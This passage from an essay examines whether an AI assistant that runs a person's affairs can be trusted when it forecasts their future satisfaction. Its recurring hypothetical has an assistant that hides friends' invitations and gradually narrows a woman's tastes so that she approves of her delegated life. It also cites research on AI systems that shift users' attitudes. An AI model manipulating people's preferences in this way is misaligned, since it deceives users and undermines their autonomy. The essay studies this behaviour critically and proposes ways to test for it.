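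Judging by present preferences would stop the assistant from narrowing the woman's tastes, but it would also hold people to attitudes they might have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the start. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that served his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

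The last objective, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. It rules out narrowing the woman's tastes because her present self objects. But it also requires agreement from the version of her who would exist only if the assistant had narrowed her tastes. If that version would rather be left alone than taken to a play, she can stop the assistant from serving the woman well as she is now. Carroll and colleagues accept that this objective often permits only inaction, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

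The ratings do not show whether a change is good. Carroll and colleagues found that they could make the influence in Bob's case look desirable by keeping the mathematics and changing the story. The woman's ratings, 3 in the first year and 9 afterwards, would also fit someone whose assistant had helped them stop drinking. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly concludes that whether an AI system should follow a person's new moral preferences depends on what caused them to shift.

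### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026) think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, they therefore propose five limits on that influence and say the system should promote the person's wellbeing within those limits. They object to ParetoUD because it always counts doing nothing as acceptable and would probably recommend it often.

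At least two of their limits might not protect the woman. One requires that her immediate wants, goals, identity and values not conflict too much. A year of narrowing could reduce that conflict, because she no longer thinks of herself as a theatregoer, so never going to the theatre no longer conflicts with her identity. Another, which they call reflective endorsement, requires her to support how things went, judged by the preferences she has at the end. Her rating of 9 suggests she would probably meet it. This is easier to satisfy than endorsement on reflection, which would require her to learn what the assistant did.

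A third limit forbids the system from making people's factual errors worse when those errors affect what they want. The assistant could not let her wrongly believe that her friends had stopped inviting her, but it could still narrow her tastes while answering every question truthfully.

A fourth tells the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This would protect her at first, but the protection weakens as the system becomes more confident about her preferences, and the system can easily become confident if she wants only three things.

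The remaining limit, bounded influence, would matter most. It caps how far and how fast her preferences may move from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. A tight cap would stop the narrowing, though it might also stop the assistant from helping someone give up drinking. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the cap, the baseline and the measure of distance, and they present their mathematics as a sketch. Their proposal makes designers state which changes they consider acceptable, but they have not yet shown that a system can follow such rules.

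### Evidence from systems in use

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a risk it calls "preference laundering", in which a system gradually turns its own objectives into its users' wishes. There is little evidence that this has happened. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) says direct evidence of commercially motivated preference shaping by deployed systems "remains limited", although experiments show that conversations with language models can change beliefs and attitudes.

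Sharma and colleagues sampled a week of Claude conversations and found no evidence that users had taken on value judgements that were not their own. But they looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed a change like the woman's.

The best field evidence comes from a social media feed. In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current affairs 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the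 chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. Someone who stopped using an assistant might similarly keep the habits and contacts it had given them, so stopping would not restore their earlier tastes.

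This study shows that a deployed system can change attitudes, but it is not an example of a system producing the approval it predicts. Neither switch significantly affected wellbeing, and the study does not show that X changed people's opinions to make them easier to please. Political opinions may also be easier to shift than a person's idea of a good life. But an assistant in charge of a delegated life would choose much more than which posts a person sees.

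Customers' ratings would not reveal such shaping. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that personalising an AI agent that argues for a particular outcome can alter users' decisions without a matching change in how they rate the agent. The paper recommends measuring influence directly, for instance by recording people's judgements beforehand and seeing how far they move towards the system's recommendation.

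### Sour grapes

If an assistant has produced a person's approval, what is that approval evidence of? The philosopher Jon Elster examines a similar question in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox has unknowingly adjusted what it wants to what it can get. He asks why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants result from having few options.

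Elster objects to only some changes in what people want. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country has learned something. Someone who deliberately trains themselves to like what they have is planning their own character. The fox has done neither, and knows no more about grapes than before. Similarly, the woman stopped wanting to see plays because they disappeared, not because she compared them with television and found television better.

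This makes her approval weak evidence that her life is good. Suppose an assistant can fit almost anyone's tastes to almost any comfortable routine, so that 95% of people in good delegated lives approve of them, as do 90% of people in poor ones. The likelihood ratio for approval is then 95/90, or about 1.06. If we start with a 50% chance that someone's life is good, learning that they approve of it raises that chance to only about 51%. Her life may still be good, but she would probably have approved of it either way.

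### Adaptation as a benefit

The opposing view is that all preferences have causes, including the ones she has now. The woman may love the theatre because of a school trip and a childhood near a city with good theatres. If a preference is suspect whenever it fits what happened to be available, her present tastes are suspect too, and there is no obvious reason to let them overrule her later ones. The philosopher Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's endorsement distinguishes these from the rest.

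Disabled people's accounts of their own lives give this view some support. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews with 153 people with physical disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, though outsiders often expect much worse.

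*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* acknowledges that people differ in what they mean by "good" on rating scales, but concludes from earlier research that this cannot be the main reason disabled people rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. Healthy people imagining a disability fail to foresee that they would adapt, and they concentrate on what they would lose. An outsider who dismissed disabled people's reports as sour grapes would be trusting a poor guess over the word of people who live with the disability.

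The reports are limited evidence for comparing two lives. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the progressive nerve disease ALS, argues that people asked about their quality of life name the good things they still experience rather than compare their life with the one they had before. Such an answer can be true without showing which life was better. Also, not everyone adapts. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites earlier work in which wellbeing fell after people became disabled, and for some the decline was long-term.

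Part of the disagreement is about why approval matters. If a good life is one you enjoy and in which you have what you want, the woman's 9 is itself a benefit, whatever caused it. If approval is a sign of something else that matters, such as friendship or the use of your abilities, its cause affects how far to trust it. Most people probably believe some of both, so her later contentment should count but not settle the matter.

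The disability cases give strong reason to believe what people say about how their lives are going, but much less reason to let an assistant remove someone's alternatives. Few people would think it acceptable to injure someone because the victim would probably adapt, and here the company that removed the alternatives would also collect the fees.

### Approval that survives disclosure

One proposal would let approval count if the person still gives it after learning how it came about. This seems fair because it accepts that preferences have causes but excludes preferences that depend on keeping the cause hidden. Disclosure would also correct a problem with hidden influence that Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) cite from the philosopher Ben Colburn in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Colburn argues that hidden influence violates a person's autonomy because it leaves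 them with preferences whose origin they cannot correctly understand.

To apply the test, someone would show the woman the invitations the assistant held back, the changes in her ratings, and any prediction that she would stop missing the theatre. They would then ask whether she still approved.

People may pass this test too easily. When a chatbot talked readers into choosing a book, most of those who had kept it still kept it after learning what the chatbot had done. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which people wrote about public issues with an AI system that suggested biased text. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice the bias or its influence. Warning them before or afterwards did not reduce the effect. According to Scientific American, attitudes shifted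 even among participants who used none of the suggested text.

Full disclosure might help more than a warning that the assistant is biased, because a list of the invitations it concealed is much more informative. But the list would not restore the woman's old tastes, so she would learn about the missed plays when she no longer cared for plays.

Some invented figures show how passing the test could be only weak evidence that a life is good, and failing it stronger evidence that it is not. Suppose that after disclosure 90% of people in a good delegated life still approve of it, as do 75% of those whom the assistant steered into a poor one. Continued approval then has a likelihood ratio of 90/75, or 1.2, which raises the probability that the life is good from 50% to 55%. Withdrawn approval has a ratio of 10/25, or 0.4, which lowers the probability from 50% to 29%.

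Still, people may be right to keep a choice after learning that someone steered them into it. A man who loves singing in a choir has no reason to stop when he finds out that his sister tricked him into joining. Failing the test can also mislead, because the woman might be so angry with the assistant that she rejects evenings she had enjoyed.

The test would be stronger if it restored the alternatives as well as describing them. If the woman spent a few months seeing her old friends and going to plays again, and still preferred her quiet evenings, she would have made the comparison the fox never made. If her old tastes returned, her approval had probably depended on having no alternatives.

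She could also set conditions before she delegates. Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about how their preferences are formed, and that these deserve attention too. She might let the assistant introduce her to new pleasures but forbid it to hide invitations from friends. If she later approved of a life that had changed her only in ways she had agreed to, her approval would deserve more weight, because she would have helped plan the change. But she would be setting these conditions before she knew what the delegated life was like, so she might forbid a change she would have been right to welcome.

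## Which tests a forecast should pass, and a worked case

A woman who has set limits on how an assistant may change her still has to decide whether to believe its forecast of 8 without being able to check its reasoning. People often face the same problem with experts. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two specialists who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each specialist gives, how many other experts agree with each, how people who assess experts rate the two, what interests each has, and how often each has been right before.

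A language model's arguments are weak evidence that its forecast is right. Goldman thinks a listener can learn something when one expert can answer every objection and the other cannot, but he warns that speed and polish can mislead, since a well-coached witness has both. A language model answers quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right. Credentials do not help yet either, because nobody seems to certify preference forecasters.

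Goldman suspects that an expert's track record is the best evidence of whether to trust them, and he explains how a layperson can use it. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Someone who is repeatedly right about such dates must have a special way of knowing. A preference forecast also becomes checkable, because in three years the customer can say how they rate their life. But unlike an eclipse prediction, the forecast can change the outcome it predicts, so the forecaster's record needs more protection than an astronomer's does.

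### Seven tests

The tests below begin with what a person can check by reading the forecast and end with what only a long study can supply.

| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| A stated target and date | "You will rate your life 8 out of 10 in December 2029" | "You'll love it" |
| A forecast for both lives | Ratings for delegating and for declining, with the same target and date | A rating for the delegated life only |
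| A range as well as an average | "Most people like you would give 6 to 9, but one in ten would give 3" | "8" |
| A record on comparable changes | Results for people who gave up most of their decisions for years | Results for film recommendations or meeting times |
| A forecaster with no stake and no control | An outsider who earns the same fee whatever the answer | The company that sells the assistant and runs the life |
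| A withheld-forecast group | Forecasts also come true for people who never heard them | Forecasts come true only for people who heard them |
| Independent follow-up | An outside body questions everyone who started, including those who left | The company surveys its current customers |

The order of the tests matters because nobody can keep a record of forecasts as vague as "you'll love it", and a record that covers only the delegated life cannot show that declining would have been worse. Someone who gets only a vague promise can ignore it without applying the later tests. Failing a later test is less damaging. For example, a precise forecast from a company that stands to gain still carries some information, though the person has to discount it.

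The outsider should also keep the forecast from the assistant, which could otherwise steer its customer towards the predicted 8 by December 2029, even if the forecaster had nothing to gain.

### Sealing the forecasts

To set up a withheld-forecast group, the forecaster writes down a prediction for every participant before the delegated life begins and deposits it with an outside body. A randomly chosen half of the participants then hear their own predictions. After three years, the outside body asks everyone for a rating, opens the predictions and compares them with the ratings.

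The difference between the half who heard the forecast and the half who did not shows the effect of hearing it. The errors for the second half show how well the forecaster predicts when hearing the forecast cannot help make it come true.

The draw is necessary because forecasts are not assigned at random in ordinary use. People who hear "8" differ from people who hear "5" in the traits that led the system to predict different ratings. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that this can make it impossible to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of those traits. Randomising the predictions is one of three solutions the paper identifies. Another is available when a system announces only a few distinct values. For example, if an assistant rounds to whole numbers, two nearly identical customers with underlying scores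 of 7.4 and 7.6 hear "7" and "8". A company could look for a jump in later ratings between such pairs without running an experiment.

Announcing a forecast before people choose can also change who delegates. Suppose 100 people hear an encouraging forecast before choosing and 70 of them delegate, while only 40 of another 100 do so without hearing one. The extra 30 may be people whom delegation suits less well. Their low ratings would then pull down the average rating among delegators who heard the forecast, even if hearing it lowered nobody's rating. One solution is to reveal the forecasts only after everyone has chosen. Another is to compare all 100 people in each group, whatever they chose. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a wellbeing app, similarly analysed all participants regardless of how much they used the app.

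### Medicine's experience with predictions that doctors act on

Doctors face a harsher form of this problem. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary patient, Hans, who is 62 and in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family stop life support and he dies. His death doesn't show that the prognosis was right, because without life support he would have died even if it was wrong, and nobody can now find out which it was. Doctors do find out when a prognosis was too hopeful, and Mertens and colleagues fear that this one-sided feedback pushes them towards pessimism.

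They recommend keeping research results from the treating doctors wherever good care allows. They cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies of coma prognosis reported this blinding. *Gap Analysis Regarding Prognostication in Neurocritical Care*, a joint statement by two professional societies, identifies the lack of blinding and the early withdrawal of treatment as the two largest gaps in prognosis after cardiac arrest.

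Studying patients whose treatment continued partly avoids this bias. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 people who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had recovered well. A single bad sign was not always reliable. Of the 29 patients who recovered well and had their basic eye reflexes tested in the first week, 5 had lacked them. None of the patients with two or more bad signs within two weeks recovered well. However, the doctors had seen the test results, and the study left out patients whose treatment had stopped early, so Goetze and colleagues do not claim to have removed the bias completely.

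A prediction can stay accurate while doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients. Those with fast-growing tumours die sooner than before, which makes the model look better at telling the two groups apart. An assistant could do something similar if it forecast that sociable customers would be unhappy and then put less effort into their arrangements.

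A forecast can also prove wrong because people act on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the patient's pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the theory, makes the same point about warnings that a pupil may drop out of school, which should make dropping out less likely. Similarly, if an assistant forecasts that someone will be lonely by the second year, and they avoid this by protecting their Thursday dinners, the forecast was useful even though it proved wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomised trials, and models that predict a patient's outcome under each available treatment. The second remedy is similar to asking an assistant for a forecast of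 both lives.

Medical researchers have already run trials that randomly chose which patients' predictions to disclose. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports one with 15,965 hospital patients, in which an AI system read heart traces and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others.

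In a trial covering more than 6,000 patients with acute kidney injury, half of the care providers received an alert about the condition, but their patients did no better overall than the others. Physician's Weekly reported that at two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died with an alert, compared with 8.6% without one. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a later meta-analysis, notes that the investigators thought this harm was real. The alerts concerned a present condition rather than a distant outcome, but the result is a reason not to assume that telling people more is harmless.

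These trials measured whether telling people a forecast helps. To measure accuracy, hospitals use a silent trial, in which a model makes live predictions that clinicians cannot see. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen affected infant above an unaffected one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, partly because the new infants differed in age and the format of the scans had changed. After repairs, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. The withheld-forecast design combines the two methods. Half of the participants are not told their forecasts, which makes their half a silent trial, and comparing them with the half who are told shows the effect of telling. Even in hospitals, silent trials still have no formal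 guidance, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

### What the design misses

The design cannot detect preference shaping, because the same assistant runs the lives of both halves. Participants who never learn their own forecast can also pick up expectations elsewhere, for example from company advertisements that show roughly how the company hopes they will feel.

The next gap is data on people who leave. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of a companion chatbot service but could question only 439 of them again about a year later, and 108 of those had given up chatbots. Some studies do not look for leavers at all. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) sent the invitation to its last follow-up only to people who had completed the full study.

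Suppose 200 people delegate. After three years, 160 are still delegating and rate their lives 7. The other 40 have left, are still rebuilding their affairs, and rate their lives 3. A survey of current customers would give 7, but the average for everyone who took up the offer would be 6.2.

Some changes may also appear only after a study ends. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. By the end of the fortnight, the fourteen-day group felt slightly less lonely than the one-day group, but no more competent or in control of their lives. Differences in competence and autonomy appeared only in a survey two weeks later, when participants were free to use AI again. A study that ended after the fortnight would have missed them. Similarly,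 a three-year study of delegation could miss what happens in the sixth year, when someone tries to manage their own affairs again and finds they no longer can.

### The running case

Suppose the company has run such a study. The results here are invented. For each of 600 people, the assistant forecast a rating of 8 if they delegated and 7 if they did not. Of these, 400 delegated, and a random 200 of them heard their forecast after signing up. The 200 people who declined to delegate heard nothing. Three years later an outside body collected ratings from everyone, including people who had left.

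| Group | Forecast | Average rating | Difference from those who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated and heard the forecast | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Delegated and did not hear it | 8 | 6 | −1 |
| Declined | 7 | 7 | |

The assistant forecast a gain of one point. People who heard the forecast gained nothing, and those who did not hear it lost a point. If the company had told everyone the forecast, its records would not have shown that loss. The forecast for the self-run life was exactly right, so the assistant was too optimistic only about the product.

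Luck is an unlikely explanation. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ and each group has n members, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is about

1.96 × σ√(2/n)

Powdthavee found that life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2.17 points among people with similar incomes. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between groups is therefore about 0.4 points, well below the differences in the table. With 20 people in each, it would be 1.3 points, and the results could easily be due to chance. A study with about 75 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, and that is a small study for a company with thousands of customers.

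The extra point among people who heard the forecast is harder to interpret. If it reflects real liking, delegating left them no better or worse off, but if it is only anchoring, they lost a point like the others. Asking them at random moments how they felt would help show which it is, because people are unlikely to adjust such answers to match a number they heard years earlier.

The comparison with those who declined is the weakest part of the study, because they chose to decline. Their affairs may already have been in order. If those who delegated had more paperwork than they could handle and would have rated a self-run life 5, then even the people who heard no forecast gained a point. Drawing lots among undecided people, as in Levitt's coin-flip study, would remove this doubt. The rest of the calculation assumes that the groups were alike.

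An average for 200 people still leaves the result for any one person uncertain. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* illustrates this with 1,000 patients who each have a predicted mortality of 90%. About 100 of them will survive, which confirms the model. To apply the company's results to one customer, we can assume that the difference between a person's ratings of the two lives has a standard deviation of 2 points, the middle case from the earlier discussion of errors.

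| Average gain from delegating | Chance that one person would rate the delegated life higher |
|---|---|
| 1 point, as the assistant forecast | 69% |
| 0, as among people who heard the forecast | 50% |
| −1 point, as among people who did not | 31% |

Given the study, the fairly encouraging forecast amounts to an even chance at best. Delegation could still be right for her, since about three people in ten would prefer the delegated life by their own later rating. But all 600 people got the same forecast of 8 and 7, so she can't use it to tell whether she is one of them.

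### What would make the same forecast persuasive

If both groups of delegators had reported 8 and the people who declined had reported 7, the promised gain would be real on average and would not depend on hearing the promise. Her chance of preferring the delegated life would still be only 69%. That may be enough for her to delegate if she already leans that way and can easily leave. A forecast of 8 for delegating and 5 for declining, with an equally good record, would raise her chance to 93%.

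She should also want evidence that the system can distinguish people who would gain from those who would lose. It would be some evidence if, among people who never heard a forecast, most of those predicted to gain did gain and most of those predicted to lose did lose. The evidence would be stronger if the gains lasted after people had lived with the old alternatives again for a few months.

A forecast against delegating needs much less support. Suppose the company's own assistant predicts 5 if she delegates and 7 if she declines. Uncorrected, and with the same standard deviation, these predictions give an 84% chance that she would prefer to run her own life. If the assistant's predictions for the delegated life are usually two points too high, as in the invented study, the gap grows to four points and the chance to 98%. Nobody can be sure that the same bias affects warnings, but correcting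 for a bias towards delegation can only strengthen a warning.

Goldman cites figures from medicine that suggest how rare such warnings might be. In a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors did. Companies may have sponsored research on better drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap. If it did, only about one in eight unfavourable conclusions from company-sponsored research would have been reported. Consider an otherwise honest forecaster that would be right 80% of the time, but withholds about seven in eight of its warnings at random. Its prediction of approval would raise an even chance of approval only to 52%, while a warning would still lower that chance to 20%.

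Warnings are difficult to test, however. A person who heeds one and declines never learns whether it was mistaken, just as Hans's family never could. The only way to find out is to withhold a credible forecast of misery from some people and let them delegate, which few ethics committees would allow. A reasonable compromise is to share the forecast with everyone for whom it falls below an agreed level, leave them out of the comparison, and accept that we will learn little about how accurate warnings are.

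### Which tests can start now

Anyone can already ask for a target, a date, both lives and a range, and can ask who gains from the answer. The first four are necessary but easy to fake, because an assistant could supply them in a minute and an invented range looks the same as a sound one until someone checks it.

Forecasts can also be tested in short trials. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension to block 36 AI services, and paid people $80 for completing the fortnight. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, yet those who gave it up for longer met more people in person, and some described asking friends or relatives for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Before a trial like this, a forecaster could seal a prediction of each person's loneliness and reveal half of the predictions. Inaccurate predictions would be a bad sign for its three-year forecasts, but accurate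 ones would be only weak evidence for them, because two weeks without a chatbot is very different from three years of a life delegated to AI.

A longer trial would also have to guard against uneven response rates and a selective sample. In this trial, the final survey reached 86% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks but only 74% of those who gave it up for a day. Everyone in the study had been willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, so it left out people who felt they could not do without AI. Those people may be the most likely to delegate their lives to it.

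The remaining tests need evidence that computing can't supply, because it has to come from people who have lived delegated lives for years: a record on comparable changes, a three-year comparison with a group whose forecasts were withheld, and the verdicts of people who left. Companies have to seal the forecasts before customers begin, so any delay in starting postpones the results. A company that sealed its first forecasts this month could open them at the end of 2029. If it told every early customer their forecast, it would permanently lose the comparison with the withheld group.

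### Are these standards too strict?

A woman thinking of moving to Norway listens to someone who went, allows for that person's temperament, and decides without asking for a control group. If such advice is good enough for emigration or marriage, it seems unfair to demand a randomised trial of a forecast that may rest on far more evidence than any friend has.

Part of the answer is that the friend passes several of the tests without anyone noticing. She has made the change herself, earns nothing if the woman follows her, and will not run the woman's life in Norway. The woman can also ask her about people who came home. The assistant has none of these advantages, so the woman would need other evidence to trust it as much.

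An assistant's bias also affects more people than a friend's poor judgement. If the assistant overrates the delegated life by half a point, it does so for every customer, and these errors do not cancel out as the errors of different friends might. Many of those customers would find the choice hard to undo.

Asking a second assistant may not help. Goldman shows that a second source's agreement adds nothing if it is equally likely to agree whether the first is right or wrong, as with a guru's disciples. If an honest forecaster has raised the chance of approval from 50% to 80%, agreement from an independent forecaster of the same quality would raise it to 94%. But if the second system learned from much the same text and would echo the first nine times in ten, right or wrong, the chance stays at 80%, even if ten such systems agree.

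The objection is a good reason not to apply every test to every decision. Someone who wants to try an assistant for a month while keeping control of their accounts can learn more from the month than from a forecast, and needs little beyond a clear statement of what they are agreeing to. The person losing their home because of unpaid bills cannot wait until 2029 for a record. They may be right to accept the offer, but their reason would be the bills, which they can check today, not the 8.
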